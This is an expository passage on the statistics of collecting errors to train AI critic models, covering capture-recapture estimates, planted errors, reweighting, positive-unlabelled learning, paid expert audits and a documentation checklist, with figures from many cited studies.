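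The usual error bars don't reveal how wrong the estimate can be. *Estimating Omissions from Searches* (Webster and Kemp, 2012) derives a refined estimate of the number of missed items, $(n_1 - m + 1)(n_2 - m + 1)/m$, and its standard deviation. For the invented detectors these come to 53 and 10, so the estimate looks precise but is wrong by a factor of six. The paper also describes a real literature search in which two people found 177 and 265 relevant papers, with 171 in common. The formula implies that about four were missing. That may well be right, but Webster and Kemp warn that the method fails worst when some items are much harder to find than others, because both searchers can miss nearly all of the hard ones.

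As the table shows, sorting the errors into kinds removes the bias for conspicuous and subtle errors, if the sorting captures what makes an error hard to detect. It doesn't help with the last 100 errors, because neither detector lists any of them. The formula gives zero divided by zero, and nothing in the data indicates that this kind of error exists. *Estimating the observable population size from biased samples* (2016) describes the same limit for unequal detection in general.

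*Quantitative Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models to Control Software Inspections* (Briand, El Emam and colleagues, 1997) compared several estimators with the true defect counts, using inspections of requirements documents by professionals at a NASA centre. The estimates were generally too low, and with fewer than four inspectors no method was accurate enough to use. With four or five, the best methods allowed some defects to be harder to find than others, and their median error was between 5% and 16%. For some documents, the "true" count was only the number of defects found during later development work, so the estimates may have been even further below the real number.

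Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam, in *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections*, tried to correct the bias by sorting defects according to how many inspectors had found them. One version separates the defects that only one inspector reported from all the others. This improved the estimates, though the test document contained spelling and grammar mistakes, not software defects.

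More detectors help for the same reason. Anne Chao's estimator adds $f_1^2/(2f_2)$ to the number of errors found, where $f_1$ is the number that exactly one detector found and $f_2$ the number that exactly two found. With five detectors like those in the table, the estimate would be about 889, close to the 900 errors they could in principle find. *Using Chao's Estimator as a Stopping Criterion for Technology-Assisted Review* (2024) uses such estimates to decide when reviewers can stop searching a set of documents, which saved work in simulations.

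These estimates assume that the detectors work independently within each kind of error, but model judges mostly don't. If the two detectors' catches of subtle errors had a correlation of 0.56, which Hossain and colleagues measured for the mistakes of three frontier judges, both detectors would catch about 39 of the same subtle errors instead of 12. The estimate for subtle errors would then fall from 300 to 93. Sorting errors by difficulty may not remove this correlation, because Hossain and colleagues also found that adjusting for how hard the items were for weaker models barely changed the correlation between frontier judges.

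They found a correlation of only 0.07 between a frontier judge and a small open model, which suggests pairing a strong detector with a weak one. But these judges were choosing between two responses, so the result may not hold for finding errors. Using a different type of judge may not be enough either. When Rao and Callison-Burch repeated their test of classifiers against language models, this time using a second vendor's classifier, they again found mostly correlated errors. People and test suites are probably better partners for a model judge, at least for errors they can detect.

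Someone also has to decide whether two detectors have found the same error, since one critique may object to a false lemma and another to the conclusion that depends on it. *Linkage Free Dual System Estimation* (2019) notes that capture-recapture usually needs perfect matching to be unbiased. Missing a tenth of the 396 matches would raise the estimate from 736 to 818. The higher figure is closer to the truth only because the missed matches partly offset a separate underestimate.

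### Planted errors

A developer can plant known errors in outputs and count how many the detector catches. Briand and colleagues trace the idea in software to a 1972 proposal by Mills. If testers find 60 of 100 planted defects and 30 natural ones, there should be about 50 natural defects in total. This works only if planted and natural defects are equally easy to find. Musa and colleagues objected that planted defects are much easier to find, but in the CriticGPT study they were harder to find than the natural bugs people had already detected.

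Whoever plants an error partly controls how hard it is to find. *FLAWS* used a model to remove any planted error that the model predicted a model reviewer would identify more than about 20% of the time. A detector's recall on such a set depends on this filter as well as on the detector's skill, so dividing the number of natural errors the detector finds by that recall would give a meaningless estimate of the total.

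Detection rates for each kind of planted error are more useful. In *To Err Is Human*, Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025) built a checker from GPT-5 and ran it on 2,500 published AI papers. To estimate its recall, they planted 90 errors in copies of five papers that team members had co-written. The checker caught 60.0% of them, ranging from 66.7% of errors in mathematics and formulas to 53.8% of wrong cross-references. It flagged an average of 4.66 mistakes per published paper, and 83.2% of the flags in a sample that people checked were right. Together these figures imply about 6.5 real mistakes per paper, of which the checker found 3.9.

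The estimate of 6.5 covers only mistakes like the planted ones. Bianchi and colleagues excluded questions of judgement, so the 60% doesn't apply to a badly designed experiment or an overstated conclusion. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026) does plant overstated claims. It uses a fixed list of error types, and several of these produce errors that contradict another part of the manuscript. In one example, a planted statement that the researchers trained and tested on the same data contradicts the setup section, which still describes separate sets. A reviewer can catch this by comparing the two passages. If the researchers had really made that mistake, the setup section would probably have described it too, leaving no contradiction to find.

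Planting errors can still expose a blind spot that capture-recapture can't. If an expert plants 50 errors in a specialist subject and the detector catches none, $e(x)$ is close to zero for that kind of error. The expert can't estimate from this how many such errors the model makes, because the collection contains none to scale up, but a random audit by someone with the same expertise could provide an estimate. Neither method helps with a kind of error that nobody has thought of.

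### Later evidence

Some errors come to light only after people have relied on an output. A programmer reverts a change because it broke something, a journal retracts a paper, or the outcome shows that a forecast was wrong. For scientific papers, Bianchi and colleagues mention PubPeer, where researchers post concerns about published work, and Retraction Watch, which tracks retractions. Such evidence can expose errors that every reviewer missed, because a program can crash even if its code looked convincing.

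Counting errors that surface later favours errors with traceable consequences. Somebody has to use the output, the error has to cause a visible problem, and somebody has to trace the problem back to the error. Errors in a popular product's code meet these conditions more often than errors in a memo that nobody reads again. A bug that stops a program will surface sooner than one that makes its results 2% too high. Retractions favour papers that attract scrutiny, and some are for misconduct.

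The evidence can also be wrong about individual outputs. Programmers revert working code when plans change. Events that a forecaster gives a 70% chance should fail to happen three times in ten, so one failed forecast doesn't show that the reasoning was bad. Many forecasts together can reveal poor calibration, but they don't show where any one argument went wrong, and a critic's training data needs that information.

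Recent outputs also seem to have fewer errors because there has been less time to find them. If half of all serious bugs surface within six months, last month's code will look much cleaner than last year's, even if the model hasn't improved. Developers therefore need to compare outputs that have been in use for the same length of time, and they may have replaced the model by the time they have an answer.

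The detector also affects which errors surface later. If programmers fix every bug it flags before release, only the bugs it missed can cause failures, so its recall on those failures will be zero however good it is. To measure recall from later failures, a team has to run the detector without acting on its flags, which is acceptable for low-stakes work but not for a suspected security hole. The alternative is to run the detector on archived outputs that went into use before it existed.

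### Signs of skew and undecidable cases

A developer who can't run a large audit can still look for signs of a skewed collection. The clearest sign is that a kind of error disappears from the collection when the detector changes. For example, complaints about code quality would disappear if tests replaced METR's maintainers. Another sign is that two detectors rarely find the same errors of a given kind. In the invented example, 89% of the subtle errors found appear on only one detector's list, compared with 33% of the conspicuous ones. A high percentage suggests that both detectors are missing many more errors of that kind.

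With enough kinds of error to compare, some differences will appear by chance. *Measurement Under Selection* (2026) measured this risk by randomly shuffling which examples counted as errors, so that any pattern found afterwards was false. Checking each pattern on examples held back from the search reduced the number of false reports. Two detectors can also agree closely because they miss the same errors, so the absence of such differences isn't evidence that a collection is balanced.

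Some outputs stay unresolved even after a careful check. *Prior Audit-Repair Context Shifts LLM Verifier Thresholds Toward Leniency* (2026) reviewed 50 cases in which a model had flagged a step in a solution that the existing labels called error-free. The rubric allowed four verdicts on each flag: wrong; right, with the label wrong; "defensible", because a stricter reader might object to a gap in the argument; or "unclear", because the solution supported neither reading. One author judged all 50, so we don't know how often a second reviewer would have disagreed.

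Suppose the experts in the 500-output audit find 24 errors and can't decide on another 30 outputs. The error rate in the sample is between 4.8% and 10.8%, and the detector's recall is between 54% and 35%, before allowing for sampling error. Checking more outputs won't narrow these ranges if the experts remain undecided about the same proportion of them. The experts could settle the undecided cases by agreeing on a stricter or looser standard, but that would change what counts as an error.

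If all the experts share a misconception, they will mark an output that repeats it as correct without hesitation, so the error, unlike an undecided case, leaves no record. Nobody will think to plant it in a test either. Only later evidence could reveal it, and for many legal arguments or readings of a historical source, such evidence may never appear.

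## Correcting the collection

An audit gives a rough estimate of how likely the detector is to catch each kind of error. Depending on the problem, the developer can then use these estimates to reweight the errors already collected, change how training treats the outputs that the detector passed, or collect new errors.

### Weighting the errors already collected

The simplest correction gives each collected error the weight $1/e(x)$, so that it represents itself and the errors of its kind that the detector missed. In the invented example of 1,000 errors, each of the 480 conspicuous errors gets a weight of 1/0.8 = 1.25, and each of the 60 subtle ones gets 1/0.2 = 5. The weighted totals are 600 and 300, which match the numbers of conspicuous and subtle errors the model made.

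Weighting adds no information. Statisticians describe what it costs with an effective sample size,

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum w\right)^2}{\sum w^2} = \frac{900^2}{480 \times 1.25^2 + 60 \times 5^2} = 360.$$

The 540 weighted errors are therefore worth about as much as 360 errors drawn in the right proportions. The critic still learns about subtle errors from only 60 examples, and a large model may memorise them instead of learning what they have in common.

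The developer also has to estimate $e(x)$. In the invented audit of 500 passed outputs, experts found about 13 subtle errors, which puts the detection probability for subtle errors near 0.2. The 95% interval runs from about 0.13 to 0.29, so the right weight could be from 3.4 to 7.9. Guessing too low does more harm than guessing too high by the same factor. If the true value is 0.2, an estimate of 0.4 yields 150 subtle errors instead of 300, but an estimate of 0.1 yields 600. *Beyond the Selected Completely At Random Assumption* derives a formula for the bias of a trained classifier that shows the same asymmetry. This asymmetry is a reason to cap large weights.

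Some estimates need no extra checks. Chen and colleagues show how to make them when cases are randomly assigned to decision-makers with different habits. Suppose one review team opens 60% of its outputs and finds errors in 12% of all the outputs it was assigned, while another opens 20% and finds errors in 6%. The first team opened 40 points more and found 6 points more errors, so the estimated overall error rate is 6/40, or 15%. This assumes that reviewers recognise every error in the outputs they open, and that the gap between the teams' opening rates is the same for faulty outputs as for sound ones. The second assumption is doubtful if both teams open suspicious outputs first. Without it, the error rate could be anywhere from 12% to 52%.

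Weighting can't recover the 100 errors that the detector misses every time. Closing that gap takes another source of information, as *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (De-Arteaga, Jeanselme and colleagues, 2021) points out about a similar gap in child-protection data.

### Treating passed outputs as unlabelled

Reweighting the errors doesn't account for the 460 faulty outputs that the detector passed. Positive-unlabelled learning treats every passed output as unlabelled instead of correct. The simplest version assumes that errors are "selected completely at random", meaning that the detector catches every error with the same probability $c$. The developer trains a model to predict the probability that the detector flags an output, then divides that probability by $c$ to get the chance that the output contains an error. If $c$ is 0.54 and the detector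 flags 27% of outputs of some type, then half of all outputs of that type contain an error.

Selection by conspicuousness breaks this assumption. In the first section's example, one output has a 0.9 probability of containing a subtle error, and another has a 0.3 probability of containing a conspicuous one. The detector flags them with probabilities 0.18 and 0.24. Dividing both by 0.54 gives 0.33 and 0.44, so the output that is less likely to be wrong still looks worse. Dividing each by the probability of detecting its kind of error gives the correct 0.9 and 0.3. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of verifier errors in reinforcement learning, includes a similar result. If a verifier's mistakes depend only on whether the output is right, they only shift and shrink the average reward, but mistakes that depend on the kind of error can also change which output earns more.

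When the developer knows $e(x)$ for each kind, *Beyond the Selected Completely At Random Assumption* gives a method for using the passed outputs. Each flagged error enters the training set twice, once as an error with weight $1/e(x)$ and once as a correct output with the negative weight $1 - 1/e(x)$. For the 60 subtle errors, the negative weights are −4 each and −240 in total, which on average cancels the 240 subtle errors among the passed outputs. The negative weights of the 480 conspicuous errors add up to −120 and cancel the 120 that the detector missed. The detector flagged no errors of the same kind as the last 100, so training still treats those as correct.

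The same paper describes a method that estimates $e(x)$ and the classifier together. It works only if detection depends on fewer attributes than the presence of an error does. That could be reasonable if detection depended on recorded facts such as an answer's length and the reviewer's subject, but it is less so if reviewers respond to how convincing the text is, since the critic has to judge the same text. In tests on eight datasets, the method almost always beat methods that assumed constant detection, which sometimes did worse than treating every unlabelled example as negative. But the researchers had created the selection artificially from known attributes, with detection probabilities between 0.2 and 0.8, so every positive example had some chance of being detected.

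No published study seems to have tried inverse weights or positive-unlabelled learning on a critic that writes critiques. *Steer LLM Latents for Hallucination Detection* (2025) comes fairly close. It trains a detector on a small labelled set and a large pool of ordinary model outputs, which it treats as a mixture of true and false statements. But the detector only classifies an answer, while a critic has to describe what is wrong with it.

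*Positive-Unlabeled Learning for Agent Safety False Alarm Auditing* (Yan, Gao and colleagues, 2026) addresses selection by the detector itself. It presents a method for finding safe agent runs among those that a safety monitor flagged as dangerous. The only known safe runs were ones that the monitor had accepted, and these differed systematically from the safe runs it had flagged. A critic developer has the same problem when the known errors are the ones that the detector caught. The method shifts the known safe runs towards the monitor's decision boundary and reduces the penalty for ranking a plausible false alarm as safe. When reviewers could read only 5% of the alarms, it found 33.3% more false alarms than the strongest of eight existing positive-unlabelled methods. But the four test settings had only 510 alarms in total, so the gain may be only a handful of cases.

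Xu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards*, trained models to solve problems, not to act as critics. Their method discourages answers that fail a check but never rewards an individual answer for passing. Code tests caught 82% to 91% of wrong answers, simple constraint checks on logic puzzles caught 35% to 56%, and a model looking for errors in mathematics caught 9% to 13%. With 16 attempts per problem, the smaller of two models solved 52.9% of problems on average, compared with 48.9% after ordinary training that rewarded passing answers. With a single attempt at one set of programming problems, however, it solved 26.9%, compared with 37.2% after ordinary training. Ignoring passing answers thus lowered single-attempt accuracy on those problems, and training a critic only on errors would probably lead it to raise false alarms.

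Work on process reward models provides more direct evidence that correcting false "correct" labels helps. Xie and colleagues started with Monte Carlo labels and used a judge model to discount continuations that reached the right answer by revising the step in question. They then trained the reward model in several rounds, replacing labels that strongly disagreed with its own scores.

| Training labels | First errors located, OlympiadBench | First errors located, Omni-MATH | Sound Omni-MATH solutions passed |
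|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo | 12.6% | 12.9% | 54.6% |
| After the judge's corrections | 22.5% | 20.8% | 55.7% |
| After the model's own corrections as well | 35.8% | 32.9% | 61.9% |

On Omni-MATH, the critic found far more errors without raising more false alarms. But the last stage can't correct a false label that the model agrees with, so shared blind spots would remain.

Developers can also leave out the least trustworthy labels. *Training Data Efficiency in Multimodal Process Reward Models* (2026) reports that steps labelled correct on the basis of only a few successful continuations behave like mislabelled errors and harm training. Dropping these steps avoids that harm and, unlike Zhang and colleagues' stricter rule, doesn't mark correct steps as wrong. However, it leaves fewer examples from hard problems.

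### Paying for full checks

To get examples of errors that the detector can't catch, a developer has to collect new data. The most dependable way is to have experts fully check a random sample of the outputs that the detector passed, then add the errors they find to the training set. Suppose a check costs $40 and one passed output in 20 contains an error, so that each error found costs $800. In the invented example, only about one passed output in 95 contains an error that the detector can't catch, so each of those costs nearly $3,800. These costs double if the experts recognise only half of the errors they read, and they also rise as models improve.

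Besides finding errors, the paid checks supply correct examples, because most of the checked outputs turn out to be sound. These are much better examples than outputs that merely passed. The checks also provide estimates of $e(x)$ and the confirmed error descriptions that CriticGPT's developers lacked when they trained on unaltered answers.

However, a $20,000 budget pays for only 500 checks, which find about 24 new errors. To represent all 9,460 passed outputs, each new error needs a weight of about 19, while the 540 errors that the detector caught keep a weight of 1. These weights restore the right mix, including the last kind, but the effective sample size is only about 108. A critic trained with them would depend heavily on the 24 or so new errors. It may be better to cap the weights in training and reserve some of the new errors to test whether the critic catches what the detector missed.

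Checking suspicious outputs first costs less per error found. In the earlier example of a critic whose 1,000 flags cover half of the missed errors, each recovered error costs about $174. But the critic can already find these errors, so part of the budget has to go to outputs it didn't flag. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) divides automatic checking between two models, which could help to pick outputs for experts. One model proposes as many errors as it can, and the other learns to separate substantial errors from minor or imaginary ones. Experts would still need random checks to find errors that neither model recognises.

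Giving the detector information that the critic will lack can be cheaper still, if the same information applies to many outputs. Suppose a reference solution costs $200 to write and lets a model catch half of the errors that the original detector missed. If the developer has 20 passed answers to the same problem, one of them contains a missed error on average, and the model has an even chance of catching it, so each recovered error costs $400. If every answer is to a different problem and needs its own reference solution, each recovered error costs $8,000, and random expert checks are cheaper. Mathematics datasets often come with reference solutions, which let Yang and colleagues use a small model to write critiques that would otherwise have required a powerful commercial one.

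DeepSeek's mathematicians began with randomly chosen proofs, but no study seems to have compared a critic trained on errors found by fully checking a random sample with one trained on the same number of flagged errors. It is therefore unclear how much each error that costs $800 to collect improves a critic.

### Inserting the missing kinds

Once an audit shows which kinds of error are missing, an expert can write examples of them instead of searching for them. If writing and describing an example takes as long as a full check, each one costs $40, compared with $3,800 to find one by searching. The difficulty is making the written error resemble one the model would make.

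*Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models* (Chi and Wang, 2026) addresses the mismatch between an inserted error and the text that follows it. The method starts with a chain of logical steps that a symbolic prover has verified and replaces one step with an error of a chosen type. The prover then recomputes the later steps from the false conclusion. For most error types, it also confirms that the false step doesn't follow from the earlier ones. The method then translates the chain into ordinary prose. Training Llama-3.1-8B on 5,000 of these examples raised its average F1 on ProcessBench from 4.1 to 10.0, and training on 20,000 raised it to 19.2. Some skill transferred from logic to mathematics, though the score is still poor. Chi and Wang acknowledge that their templates may not cover the errors that models make in open-ended reasoning.

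A model can also learn to plant errors that the critic misses. In *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025), a generator working on a dice problem progressed from miscounting the odd faces to taking a plain average where the problem needed a weighted one. Some of its errors still led to the right final answer, so checking answers against a key would not have found them. The trained critic still missed errors about when a theorem applies, and the researchers suspect that the generator had trouble producing them. Recchia and colleagues hope that flaws written by experts will cover areas that adversarial training doesn't reach. No study seems to have audited a collection, inserted the kinds of error it lacked, and measured the critic's recall on natural errors of those kinds.

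Training on inserted errors may not teach a model to notice natural ones, even when the two match very closely. Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, trained small models to notice mistakes in their own multiplication and Sudoku solutions. For the model gemma-3, the program that inserted multiplication errors could reproduce 99 of 100 natural errors digit for digit. After training, gemma-3 noticed 83% of the inserted errors but only 20% of the natural ones. On Sudoku, the model Qwen2.5 noticed 94% of the inserted errors and 8% of the natural ones. The researchers attribute the gap to context, because a model makes a particular mistake at a particular point for a reason, and random insertion ignores that reason. The natural errors came from a model closely related to the one that had to notice them, so the two may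 have had the same weaknesses, and a separate critic might do better.

One way to test realism is to train a classifier to tell inserted errors from natural ones. *When Does Training on Synthetic Data Provably Work?* (2026) applied this kind of test to images, and its classifier separated real from generated images with very high confidence. Yet among image classifiers trained only on generated images, those that made fewer mistakes on generated images also tended to make fewer on real ones. Inserted errors may therefore still be useful when a classifier can identify them. The multiplication experiment shows that a close match to natural errors doesn't guarantee that inserted errors work. A more direct test is to hold back the natural errors found by random checks, train the critic on inserted errors of the same kinds, and see whether its recall on the natural ones rises.

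Developers can also create conditions in which a model makes mistakes by itself. *BugPilot* (2025) had Claude Sonnet 4 add features to existing software and collected the bugs it introduced by accident. These bugs were harder for three models to fix than bugs that a model had introduced on purpose. *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (2025) turns an agent's failed repairs into new bugs for it to fix. Both projects train models to repair code rather than criticise it. *BugPilot* also identifies its accidental bugs through failing tests, so its collection still lacks the kinds of bug that tests can't catch.

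### A procedure for collectors

A developer starting a new collection could proceed as follows:

1. List the kinds of error that matter for the critic's intended use, and mark those that the planned detector can't catch.
2. For each output, record who or what checked it, why, for how long and with what information.
3. Keep passed and disputed outputs, but don't label them correct.
4. Reserve part of the budget for full checks of randomly chosen passed outputs, and hold back some of the results for testing.
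5. Use the other results to estimate $e(x)$, then weight the collected errors, with a cap on the largest weights.
6. For kinds with a detection probability near zero, give the detector references or tools if they exist, and insert errors if they don't.
7. Measure recall on the natural errors held back in step 4, and repeat the checks whenever the model or the detector changes.

Anyone who uses the dataset later needs to know how its errors were selected. Zheng and colleagues, for example, reported a discard rate for ProcessBench, and without it readers could not tell that the reported error rates might be too low. Documentation should also define what counts as an error, because this depends on context. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* notes that a minor slip can be acceptable in a proof sketch but cause a severe accident in production.

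| Fact to document | Possible entry for the invented dataset |
|---|---|
| Source | 10,000 answers from one model, with its version and the dates |
| Definition of an error | Any false step, even if the final answer is right |
| Detector | One reviewer per answer, six minutes each, no reference solution |
| Exclusions | Tasks left out in advance, with the reason for each |
| Discards | Number of disputed answers removed, by subject and kind of error |
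| Use of passed answers | Left unlabelled; correct examples come only from full checks |
| Inserted errors | Number of each kind, who wrote them and how to separate them from natural ones |
| Audit result | 500 of 9,460 passed answers checked at random; 24 errors found (6 conspicuous, 13 subtle, 5 beyond the detector) and 30 answers undecided |
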